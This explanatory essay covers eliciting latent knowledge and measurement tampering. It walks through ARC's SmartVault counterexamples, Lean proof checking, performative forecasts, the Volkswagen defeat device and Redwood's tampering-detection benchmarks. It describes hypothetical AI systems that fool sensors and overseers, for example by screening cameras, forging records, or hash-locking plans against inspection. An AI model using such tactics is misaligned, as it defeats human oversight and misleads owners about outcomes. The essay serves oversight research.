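Experiments on language models give some idea of which behavior training favors. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the model's own best guess, which can differ from the truth. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested whether the model's belief or the truth matters when people train a model to admit whether its previous answer was true. The experimenters picked very hard exam questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, so that its apparent belief was false. The gains in honesty on other tasks mostly disappeared when the trained admissions matched the truth but contradicted the model's belief, and most of the gains came back when the admissions matched the false belief instead.

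This is encouraging for the direct translator because it suggests that training on simple admissions can teach a model to report its own beliefs more widely. It also shows a drawback of labelling by the truth alone, since when the model is mistaken, a correct label trains it to say something it does not believe. However, the questions were about the model's own earlier answers, so the experiment did not test whether a model would report something its evaluators could not see.

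Evidence from methods that use one language model to describe another's internal activity is less encouraging. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) took away the internal activity and gave the describing model only the text that the other model had been given. Performance should have dropped if the method had been drawing on hidden knowledge, but on existing tests the internal activity did not seem to add anything beyond what the text supplied. The descriptions could therefore be plausible without being faithful, much as a human simulator's answers would be. This may reflect easy tests as well as weak methods, because a test that a model can pass from the text alone cannot show whether it is using the internal activity.

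*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make simulation useful to the owner. During training, the model gets information about the quality of the oversight, which ranges from poor to good. In use, people ask it to answer as if to an ideal evaluator. In the vault, the owner would ask what someone who could see everything would say about the diamond. The answer is useful only if the model extends the pattern correctly beyond the best evaluator used in training, and the owner can't check that from the footage.

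### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues used a kind of two-player game, rather than experiments, to work out which reporter training would produce. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which the training might fail. The builder then says which reporter the training should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad one that it could produce instead. If the builder can show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would avoid the bad reporter, the breaker has to find another story. Otherwise the builder needs a new proposal.

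The breaker's story may be unlikely, but it has to be possible. In it, the model must understand the question and knowingly give an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room. Disputes about what counts as a diamond do not qualify.

They chose this strict standard because they fear that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. The standard also lets them examine many proposals on paper in the time it would take to build and test one.

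The breaker objects that training on easy questions could produce the human simulator. The builder next suggests that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and label the results. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

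The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. This reporter checks all 100 weaknesses, so it gets the operator's cases right, but it misses an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

The builder can respond by using AI assistants to teach people more about the world. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these assistants are honest and capable. The breaker points out that helping people understand something may take far more computing than training a model to predict it. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computing to train than a system that could explain why each protein folds as it does. It also wouldn't be enough for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, because that model might have no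 variable for "diamond", and then they could not use it to label anything.

Since better data may not be enough, the builder can also try to penalise the human simulator for how it works. One idea is to prefer the simpler reporter, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a mapping between two sets of concepts.

Christiano and colleagues show how this can fail in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The imaginary people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a group of five live cells that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, while the human simulator needs only the rules people use to reason about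 how the objects behave. If the objects contain enough cells, the patterns take longer to describe than the rules, and a preference for simplicity selects the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

Another idea is to reward the reporter for relying on early steps in the predictor's calculation, before the predictor has worked out the footage. The breaker imagines a robber who rigs the camera in advance and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter that answers with what people will believe can therefore rely on earlier steps than one that answers with what actually happens.

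In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning strategy had to handle every counterexample described so far, so that the breaker would need a new counterexample to defeat it. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total.

One winning idea was that small changes in the world should usually produce small changes in the answer. Suppose a robber raises the screen in one second, then in half a second, and keeps halving the time until, on the tenth attempt, it goes up too fast for the camera to catch. The direct translator gives much the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty for such jumps would favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center replied that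 the predictor might store its knowledge in something like sentences. Adding "not" changes a sentence only slightly but can make it describe a very different world, so the direct translator's answers would jump as well.

These counterexamples show that a training strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show how often it would fail. Simple training on easy questions might work well in practice. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%. The 2021 report also calls one of its own arguments, against penalising reporters whose answers are inconsistent across situations, "very far from watertight". Five years later, Friedl and colleagues wrote that they were offering no solutions.

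The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later looked for a way to avoid translation. The idea is to find the normal reason the diamond appears on camera, which is that light reflects off a stable object, and then test whether the same reason explains a new prediction. If someone swapped the diamond for a fake, the prediction would fail this test even if the fake were perfect. ARC said it did not yet have an adequate definition of such an explanation.

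The same work proposes a small test world, a grid with walls, rocks and a diamond on a pressure plate. Two cameras detect the colour of what is in front of them, and the plate measures the weight on it. A robot can push things around for 200 steps before a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. The robot can use that time to trap the robber, or it can put diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and something of the right weight on the plate. ARC expected a reporter to be easy to train here, because there is little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator in such a simple world.

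### What the scenario assumes

The vault scenario depends on a strong search for plans whose footage will be rated highly, actions that can affect the sensor readings, and an owner who can't understand the plan.

A stronger search, meaning one that tries more plans, is more likely to find a tampering plan. Suppose one plan in a million produces perfect footage of the diamond in place after it is gone. A search that tries 100 plans at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding such a plan, while one that tries 100 million will find about 100. Even with a weak search, good footage doesn't prove the diamond is safe, since a robber might have tampered with the camera. But a weak search doesn't strongly favor plans that fool the owner, so the system isn't likely to choose one.

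The search must also be for plans that get good ratings. In a discussion of the essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, one participant writes that people may need to find a way to get the benefits of planning without the danger. The reply is that the danger comes from design choices, such as making a system optimise a grader's output, rather than from planning itself. A system that cared about diamonds directly would have no reason to look for plans that fool a grader. But even if someone built such a system, its owner still could not tell from good footage whether it cared about the diamond or about the footage.

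To hide a bad outcome, the system must be able to affect what the sensors report. A fake diamond produces misleading footage even when the camera works perfectly. The system could also alter the light, the cable or the recording, or let in a robber who will. Christiano and colleagues even treat a person who visits the vault as a kind of sensor, since a capable enough system could incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself. More cameras would make tampering harder, but the researchers did not want to rely on that against a system that plans well enough. If the system cannot affect any part of the process that produces these reports, it cannot earn a high rating by tampering, and the owner faces only the ordinary risks of faulty equipment and of robbers acting on their own. In the grid world, walls that kept the robot away from the cameras and the pressure plate would have much the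 same effect.

An owner who could follow the plan would see the step that puts up the screen and reject the plan, however good the footage looked. They would not need a reporter for that plan, even if the search was strong and the camera was within reach. An owner can arrange this by allowing only plans that people understand, but the vault may then be less secure against clever robbers. Christiano and colleagues also worry that if incomprehensible plans work much better, somebody will use them. The owner still needs to understand the outcome. Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's three authors, wrote in a comment on ARC's announcement that they hoped to handle thefts carried out by methods people couldn't understand, but only where people could understand the result.

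Even a perfectly honest reporter helps only if the predictor has detected the tampering. If the predictor misses the trick too, the direct translator will wrongly report that the diamond is safe. A search that relies on this predictor is then less likely to choose the trick for its effect on the camera, but it could still choose it by chance, and a robber could still use it.

The scenario does not require the system to intend to deceive anyone, because the search returns whichever plan has the highest rating and a human simulator gives the answers that training rewarded. Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside models with aims of their own, which might answer honestly in training and differently afterwards. They thought such models could be the harder part of the problem, and were unsure whether translating between the predictor's concepts and the owner's made up 50% of the remaining difficulty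 or 5%.

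## What separates the proof from the vault?

An overseer who has no idea what a system knows can still rely on a check of its work if four conditions hold:

1. The property that the overseer wants to confirm lies in the object that the system submits.
2. Whatever the checker accepts has that property.
3. The system can affect the checker only through the submitted object.
4. The property is what people want.

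When all four conditions hold, anything the checker accepts is what people wanted, regardless of who made it or what else the maker knew. A well-run proof check can meet all four, but the vault fails the first three.

### How a proof check meets the conditions

Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for checking proofs from people or programs that the overseer doesn't trust. The overseer writes a challenge file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The submitter returns a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then automatically checks the statement, the axioms and the proof, much as volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis proof.

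A proof's validity depends only on the proof itself and the rules of logic. A sound kernel accepts only valid proofs. A sandbox keeps the submitter's code away from the checker, and the overseer chooses the theorem.

Small lapses can undo this. For example, if the overseer compiled the solution file beforehand, malicious code in it could have changed the challenge file to state a different theorem. Lean's reference manual tells users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and recommends Comparator for high-risk cases such as unaligned AI and competitions with large rewards.

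The overseer can also ask the wrong question. Suppose a challenge has a blank meant for "true" or "false" and asks for a proof that the blank is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A submitter can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this valid proof, but it doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. The tool's documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition blank.

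### How the vault fails them

The diamond's location is a fact about the vault, and neither the plan nor the footage contains it. Good footage doesn't guarantee that the diamond is safe, and the system can tamper with the camera. The vault can meet the remaining condition, since a diamond on its pedestal is roughly what the owner wants.

An overseer could in principle do without the first condition if acceptance guaranteed the property in some other way. A guarantee about a proof can follow from fixed rules, but one about the diamond would have to rest on facts about lenses, cables and everything the system could do to them.

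Meeting the first condition doesn't ensure the second. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) gives the example of judging a computer function by whether it passes test cases. How the function behaves on every input is a property of the function, but it can pass the tests and still misbehave on an untested input.

### Why harder tasks make tampering more likely

Let g be the chance that a random plan succeeds honestly, and t the chance that it passes by tampering. Assume that every honest success passes and that other plans pass only by tampering. A random plan then passes with probability g + t, so a plan drawn at random from those that pass is honest with probability g/(g + t).

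Suppose g is 1/100 and t is 1/10,000. Out of a million random plans, about 10,000 succeed honestly and 100 tamper, so about 99% of the plans that pass are honest. Now suppose the robbers get much better and g falls to 1/1,000,000, while the camera stays the same. Out of a million plans, about one succeeds honestly and 100 still tamper, so only about 1% of the plans that pass are honest.

A camera's good record on easy jobs is therefore weak evidence about hard ones. To get back to 99%, the owner would need a camera that a random plan fools only once in 100 million tries, which is 10,000 times less often than before.

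With a sound checker, t is zero, so every accepted answer is correct, however rare correct answers are. If the checker has a small known chance of error, the overseer can often reduce that chance to suit the task. For example, 20 rounds of the random matrix check may miss about one wrong answer in a million. If only one submission in a million were correct, an accepted answer might be correct about 51% of the time. Another 20 rounds would raise that above 99.999%.

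### What changes when search favours the highest score

A system that tries random plans until one passes doesn't change these figures, because the first plan to pass is a random draw from all those that would. Choosing the plan with the highest score can change them a great deal. Suppose every tampering plan scores higher than every honest one, as a screen in front of the camera might. In the easier job, where 99% of passing plans are honest, the chance that the search finds and chooses a tampering plan depends on how many plans it compares:

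| Random plans compared | Chance that the winner tampers |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

If honest and tampering plans could tie for the top score, the scoring would favour tampering less. The search could still learn from earlier attempts which kinds of plan score well, and so propose tampering more often than by chance.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* suggests that sensors that random actions cannot fool may be much easier to build than sensors that a powerful AI cannot fool. But any method that proposes coherent plans will tend to raise the chance of tampering along with the chance of doing the job. The chance of accidental tampering also has a lower limit, because a plan might create another agent that deliberately tampers.

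ARC compares this with the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a number n is prime. The test picks a random number a below n, raises it to the n-th power and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes. Most other numbers soon fail, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and seven Carmichael numbers, so about 99.4% of the numbers that always pass are prime. Requiring the number to be above 5 and end in 5 excludes every prime and leaves two Carmichael numbers, 1,105 and 2,465. A less extreme requirement could have a similar effect if it were rare among primes and common among Carmichael numbers.

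Nobody has tampered with anything here. The property lies in the number itself, and the Fermat test fails because it isn't sound. The Rabin–Miller test fixes this by also examining smaller powers. For 561 with a = 2, the 560th and 280th powers both leave remainder 1, but the 140th leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the 140th power would leave 1 or 560, so the test rejects 561. For every odd composite number, at least three-quarters of the possible choices of a reveal that it isn't prime. So no search can find an odd composite that passes more than a quarter of the time, provided the overseer chooses a at random after seeing the number.

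### Two questions that people often merge

The proof and the vault differ in two ways, which people often treat as one. The first is whether the goal is a property of an object or a state of the world. The second is whether the system can influence the evidence in some way other than doing the work.

| | No other influence on the evidence | Can influence the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Property of an object** | A proof checked on a separate machine | A proof checked on a machine the agent controls |
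| **State of the world** | A weather forecast | The vault |

An agent that controls the checking machine can make it display "accepted" whatever the kernel finds. According to Lean's manual, once malicious code has compromised a user's system, "no further meaningful checks are possible". The message is then no more reliable than the vault's camera feed. But the overseer can still copy the proof to a clean machine and check it there. The vault's owner has no such option, because the diamond's location can't be copied out of the vault.

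A weather forecast is a claim about the world that people can check only with instruments. They can still judge forecasters without knowing their methods. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) uses five years of data from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Traders buy contracts on temperature ranges, such as 82–83°F, and the prices together imply a probability for each range.

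Crosier compared the market's forecasts with leading public ones in seven American cities. The market beat the National Blend of Models, the most accurate single public forecast, in six of them. Across all seven cities, the market's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was about 10% smaller by the end of the first hour of trading. Crosier could make this comparison without knowing what any trader knew.

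Relying on sensors therefore doesn't by itself create the vault's problem. The forecast is easier to judge because forecasters usually can't change tomorrow's temperature or the thermometer. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) describes weather as something humans have "very little control over", but thermometers are easier to tamper with.

On 15 April 2026, the temperature reading from the official sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, after the afternoon had begun to cool. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the sensor had recorded another unexpected spike on 6 April. Polymarket bets on the day's highest temperature depended on the sensor's readings. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes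 a trader who bet $119 on a high temperature and made $21,398. The French weather service complained to the airport police about suspected tampering, and they were still investigating when NPR reported the story. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport.

If someone did heat the sensor, the forecast then belonged in the same cell of the table as the vault. It was still about the same city's weather, but someone with money on the result could reach the thermometer.

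### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecaster might also change the event being forecast. Reynolds (2026), in *Polymarket let users bet on wildfires. Lawmakers warn that could spur arson*, reports a warning from nine US senators that bets on wildfires could encourage people to start fires or hinder firefighters. An arsonist could make a correct forecast that genuine satellite images of the fire would confirm.

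A forecast alone can often change the outcome, an effect that *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls performativity. A video site that expects a visitor to like a video may display it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a quiet road may send drivers there and make it busy. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect made reliable public forecasts of the economy impossible.

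In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can allow for its own effect. Suppose a forecast gives the share of drivers who will use a bridge, and the share who then use it is 80% minus 0.6 times the forecast. If the forecast is 80%, only 32% use the bridge, but a forecast of 50% turns out to be correct. A correct forecast always exists if the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. On a graph of the outcome against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 100%, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal where the two are equal.

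More than one forecast may be self-fulfilling. If people withdraw their savings when they expect others to, either a forecast of a calm week at a bank or a forecast of a run on it could come true. Checking afterwards whether the forecast was right wouldn't show whether the forecaster had caused a run that nobody wanted.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a new model's error after release into two parts:

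error after release = error under current conditions + change in error due to people's response

A model can reduce its prediction error by learning people's present habits or by steering, which means using people's response to its predictions to make the error smaller. Suppose a model would mispredict 20% of viewers' choices under their present habits. After its release, the site promotes the videos the model predicts people will choose, viewers follow the promotions, and the error falls to 12%. That drop of eight percentage points comes from steering. An overseer who sees only the 12% can't tell how much of the model's accuracy came from understanding viewers and how much from changing them.

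Retraining the model on later data may not reveal this. A model can be the best one for the data that its own release produces, so those data give no reason to replace it, even if another model would have had a smaller error had it been released instead. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that people can always efficiently find forecasts that shape outcomes and remain calibrated, but warns that these forecasts aren't always desirable. Calibration means, for example, that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

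The instruments may be working perfectly in all these cases, but accuracy is only part of what people want from a forecast. The vault's owner wants the system to change what happens to the diamond, while someone who asks for a forecast usually doesn't want the forecaster to arrange the result. An overseer who is testing a forecaster can keep its forecasts sealed until the outcome is known, so that publishing them can't affect the outcome. Sealing them wouldn't stop a forecaster that could make its forecast come true in another way, such as by starting a fire.

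### Is the difference only a matter of degree?

Every check happens in the physical world, including a proof check. *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics* (Deutsch, Ekert and Lupacchini, 1999) accepts that mathematical truths don't depend on physics, but argues that people's knowledge of them does. On this view, a proof is a physical process, and how far anyone can trust it depends on the physics of the computer that carries it out.

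In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer made the related argument that a proof about an abstract program can't guarantee what the program will do on a real machine. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, finds it hard to see what Fetzer was thinking, but the practical point applies to proof checkers too. The documentation for Lean's Comparator lists the operating system and the hardware among the things its users have to trust.

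If this is right, the overseer of a proof check is also looking at a sensor, the computer screen. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks methods of checking, with formal verifiers at the top, tests and physical evidence below them, and a model's own opinion near the bottom. This ranking fits the idea that proofs and camera feeds differ only in degree.

*Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* replies that Deutsch and his co-authors confuse the mathematical and physical sides of computing. For example, it is a mathematical fact that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program stops, and this has no direct implications for the laws of physics. The reply defends the claim that validity belongs to the proof itself, but it doesn't show that a particular computer reported that validity correctly.

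The objection is therefore partly right. On a real machine, t is never exactly zero. If a conjecture is false, no valid proof exists, so g is zero and every acceptance is an error. A powerful search for a proof of a false conjecture might find a bug in the kernel instead, and kernels have had bugs. An overseer should be especially careful with a surprising result from a powerful search.

The two systems differ greatly in their access to the equipment used to check them. A system that submits a proof as inert data to a machine it has never had access to can cause a false acceptance only if the data trigger a fault in the checker. The vault system can move equipment around the room where the camera stands. An overseer can also reduce a system's access to a proof checker without limiting its search for proofs, but restricting the vault system's access to the room could interfere with its job,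 because it may need to operate the doors and lights to stop a robber.

Independent people can also repeat a proof check as often as they like. Running the same kernel again may catch a temporary hardware fault but will reproduce a bug in the kernel, so they should use different programs as well as different machines. According to a talk on Lean (2026), disagreements between independent kernels can reveal bugs that neither would catch alone. Lean's Kernel Arena tests such checkers on a set of proofs, some deliberately invalid, and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. Programs that share a fault could still all miss the same error, but each new check is another chance to find one.

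Copying the vault's footage doesn't help in the same way. However many people examine it, they all depend on what one camera captured, and none of them gets another look at the pedestal. Some physical objects are easier to check repeatedly. If a system makes a new chemical, for instance, people can send samples to several laboratories that the system can't reach.

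## Can more sensors and experiments expose tampering?

The vault's owner could use other instruments, such as a hidden second camera, a scale under the diamond or an X-ray machine, to look for tampering. After ARC published its report on the SmartVault, several researchers proposed ways to use such instruments. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how each proposal could fail.

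### Hidden sensors

One proposal is to train the predictor to forecast only one set of sensors. The people who label the reporter's training examples also see a second set, perhaps extra microphones or seismographs, so they notice some tampering that the first set misses. A reporter that matches their labels has to answer correctly in those cases too.

ARC replies that a human simulator can do this as well. It predicts what every sensor will show, then what a person would conclude from all the readings, which may take little more computation than before. The system might detect the extra sensors, or infer from the owner's past behaviour where they are likely to be. If it can't tell whether a sensor exists, it can still estimate what the sensor would show and what a person would conclude from that.

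More simply, the owner could leave a hidden camera out of the training and compare its footage with the main camera's. A search that scores plans by the main camera alone gives no credit for fooling the hidden one, so the chosen plan will tend to leave the hidden camera alone if fooling it takes any effort. But some tricks meant for the main camera also fool the hidden one by accident. A good fake diamond looks right from every angle, so a hidden scale or microphone may be more useful than another camera.

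A hidden sensor also becomes less informative as people act on what it detects. Suppose a team has 100 designs for the vault's system. Ninety fool only the main camera, one fools both the main camera and a hidden one, and nine protect the diamond. If the team throws out every design that the hidden camera catches, ten remain, and nine of those protect the diamond. If the team instead reworks the 90 until they pass, and two-thirds of them end up fooling both cameras, all 100 designs pass but only 39 protect the diamond.

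### Sensors that nobody built

The owner can't put a sensor everywhere, but could install sensors in random places over many trials and train a model to predict any sensor's reading from its description. People could then use the model to predict what hundreds of sensors would show, even though only a few exist.

In training, every description matched a real sensor. A system that has learned which sensors exist may therefore treat a description of an imaginary one as evidence that something odd is happening, and its forecast may reflect that oddity instead of the room. ARC thinks this could be the most natural behaviour for a predictor with a good model of the world, because the alternative is to reason about a situation that its model rules out. Also, if the system finds and doctors every sensor in the room, the correct forecast for an extra sensor might be the doctored reading.

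In ARC's most extreme case, the system has secretly built tiny machines that replace everything in the room with imitations no sensor would detect. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make the sound of a crack and quickly produce a yolk.

### Experiments after the fact

The owner can also let the plan run and investigate afterwards. For example, a second AI might help the owner build an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty.

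An experiment can't expose tampering if the system has doctored the instruments that record it or the equipment that carries it out. The owner could try using the same sensors and motors that the system relies on, since breaking those should cripple the system too. But ARC thinks the system might get around this by building other tools for itself first, or by altering the video so that it looks innocent to a person but still carries the information the system needs.

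An experiment can also create the evidence it is meant to find. If the owner asks an AI to expose tampering, it might propose an experiment that itself tampers with the sensors, making a safe room look suspicious. If this works in any room, the owner can't use a suspicious result to determine whether there was tampering before the experiment. The owner could allow only experiments that people fully understand, but a human experimenter would then be competing against a very powerful manipulator.

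Counting steps might help, because exposing old tampering could take fewer actions than making an untouched room look tampered with. The owner would treat a room as suspicious if a short series of actions could make it look wrong. In ARC's counterexample, tampering that took 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. The shortest possible tampering takes 100 steps (when N is zero), so an experimenter in an untouched room needs about 100 steps to make anything look wrong.

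| Steps the system spent tampering | Steps needed to make the room look wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 200 | 10 |
| 600 | 50 |
| 1,100 | 100 |
| 2,100 | 200 |

The owner would easily catch the 200-step job, but the 1,100-step job looks exactly as safe as an untouched room. (ARC describes it as looking safer than an untouched room, but by ARC's own formula the two are equal.) Beyond 1,100 steps, the doctored room looks safer than the untouched one, provided the system's work also makes fresh tampering harder. An owner who chose plans by this test could favour the most thorough tampering.

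### Comparing hidden tampering with visible tampering

A system that can fake a camera image of a safe diamond could probably fake an impossible image, such as a diamond floating in mid-air, with nearly the same actions. People would recognise the floating diamond as tampering even if they didn't know how the trick worked. They could then reject any plan that closely resembled the plan that produced it. They could also interrupt a plan halfway, when the system might have started tampering but not yet hidden it.

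ARC's counterexample is a plan that stops working if anyone changes it. The system chooses its next 50,000 actions and computes their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any action changes. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the fingerprint. Changing action 34,279 might otherwise have produced visible tampering, but now it only stops the machine. A less contrived case is a chaotic environment, where a change at step 17 affects what is possible at step 140. The visible and hidden versions of the same tampering might then need different movements throughout. An owner who rejected every recognisable kind of tampering could still end up with kinds like these.

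### How Volkswagen's cars passed their tests

ARC claims only that these failures are possible. It did not try to estimate how likely they are, and it accepts that the proposals may work in practice. Some of the counterexamples require abilities far beyond those of any existing system. A less capable cheat usually cannot tamper with every instrument, and independent measurements have exposed real cheating.

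In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They drove the cars in California with portable equipment that measured the exhaust. American rules limited nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, to 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that much and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, tested them in its laboratory.

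The Volkswagens' software recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that emissions on the road were up to 40 times the limit, and that about 482,000 cars in the United States had the software. Volkswagen put the worldwide number at about 11 million.

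The laboratory's instruments had worked correctly, because the software changed the car's behaviour and left the readings alone. The road test acted as a hidden sensor that the software did not detect. It was also hard to cheat, because software that made the car run cleanly whenever it was on the road would have made it clean in normal use. To cheat, the software would have had to detect the measuring equipment.

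The road test showed a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for repairs in December 2014. The California regulator then ran cars through one part of the standard laboratory test repeatedly, and emissions rose as the run went on. Volkswagen admitted what the software did only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

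The regulators designed their new tests after Volkswagen had written the software, much as an overseer makes the random choices for a matrix check after the prover has committed to an answer. The vault's owner may lack this advantage, because a system that plans as it goes could respond to each new test.

### Looking for tampering inside the model

If instruments can't show whether tampering occurred, the owner can look for signs of it inside the predictor. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, a 2023 paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents four datasets for testing this idea. Each example is a text with several yes-or-no measurements of one outcome.

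| Dataset | Text | Measurements | Example of a fake success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python program in which a protector and a robber change a list that starts with a "Diamond" object in it | The list's greatest shine and greatest hardness, and whether "Diamond" appears when the program prints it | The diamond has gone, but the list holds a hard rock and altered functions report the right shine and name |
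| Generated stories | A story in which an AI plans how to reach a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transaction records | The AI builds a copy of the bank's website and forges the records |
| Text properties | A passage and a list of conditional rules for rewriting it | Whether the rewritten passage has positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | The last rule's condition is false, but other rules add similar features |
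| Function correctness | A programming problem, some tests and a proposed function | Whether the function passes each test | A function for adding two numbers doubles the first one, which gives the right answer for 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

A language model first learns to predict the measurements from the text. Researchers then try to turn it into a detector that separates real successes from fake ones, in which every measurement is positive but the outcome did not happen. They train the detector without labels for which successes are fake.

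Some examples are trusted because they are simple enough for people to rule out tampering. In the untrusted examples, tampering sometimes succeeds, and nobody has labeled the examples where it does. The vault dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples, built from 29 simple action templates, and 20,000 untrusted ones, which also use 76 harder templates. A tenth of the untrusted examples are fake successes.

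Redwood's most promising method uses examples of failed tampering. If some measurements are positive and others are negative, someone has probably tampered with only some of them. Redwood trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, hoping it would also detect tampering that had fooled every measurement.

They tried three other methods:

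- A "dirtiness" probe learned to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the guess that fake successes would look stranger than real ones.
- Concept erasure removed the information about whether all the measurements were positive from the model's internal activity, then trained a probe on the trusted examples.
- Exclusion fine-tuning trained the model to predict each measurement on every example, but left out untrusted successes when training its overall verdict.

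The researchers compared these with two baselines, one that trained the model only on the trusted examples and one that treated all the measurements as correct. As an upper bound, they trained a probe on the true answers, which a real overseer would not have. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

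On the vault dataset, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89, all better than the baselines. The researchers say in one place that the ceiling was well out of reach and in another that it was almost matched. On the stories, the probes beat the baselines but fell well short of the nearly perfect ceiling, and some methods trained only on trusted examples did worse than chance. On text properties, the evidence probe also beat the baselines but did not come close to the ceiling. On function correctness, none of the four methods beat the simplest baseline.

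In a variation particularly relevant to the vault, the researchers added a statement to each story about whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and the evidence probe stopped working. The probe may have learned to detect whether the overseer would notice tampering instead of whether anyone had tampered, which is another form of the human simulator's error.

These models were small even for 2023, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The examples were also fixed in advance, so no system was trying to get past the detector.

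### Why tampering might be easier to detect than other secrets

The Redwood researchers give two reasons why tampering may be easier to detect than other things a model knows, although they call the argument speculative. The first is that clumsy tampering leaves clues. If a system hacks only one of two cameras, their footage will disagree. By contrast, if a clumsy attempt to guard the diamond fails, both cameras show an empty pedestal. If the predictor represents a tampering plan as one that could easily have left clues, a probe might recognise the plan even when it leaves none.

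The second reason is that different causes make measurements agree in real and fake successes. Two cameras normally agree because both point at the same diamond, but after tampering they agree because someone has made their pictures match. A model that predicts both pictures may represent this difference.

Both arguments need several measurements, or one detailed enough to contradict itself, such as a video. Failed tampering leaves no strong clues in the text and function datasets. This might explain the poor results there, but the researchers were unsure. Outsiders also pose a problem, because if the system stops a robber from hacking the cameras, the predictor may represent the same kind of clues as it would for successful tampering, even though the diamond is safe.

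The researchers later compared their work with weak-to-strong generalization, the problem of training a strong model well when its supervisor understands less than the model does. OpenAI researchers had studied this problem by training a language model on a smaller one's labels. Tampering is a special case in which the supervisor's measurements would be good enough if nobody interfered with them, so the supervisor's innocent mistakes matter less.

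OpenAI's researchers sometimes got better results by training the strong model to be confident, perhaps because the truth stands out more clearly inside it than its supervisor's opinion does. The Redwood researchers doubted that the truth would stand out this way in models trained on human writing or doctored measurements, where what people believe may stand out more. They hoped instead to use the more specific clues they thought tampering offered, but admitted that they had no precise definition of the structure their methods relied on.

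### Asking whether good readings have the usual cause

ARC's idea of testing whether good footage has its normal explanation is known more generally as mechanistic anomaly detection. This method tests whether a model produced an output for the same reasons as it did on trusted examples. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the task as one where the overseer has a model, some inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and other inputs to classify as normal or anomalous.

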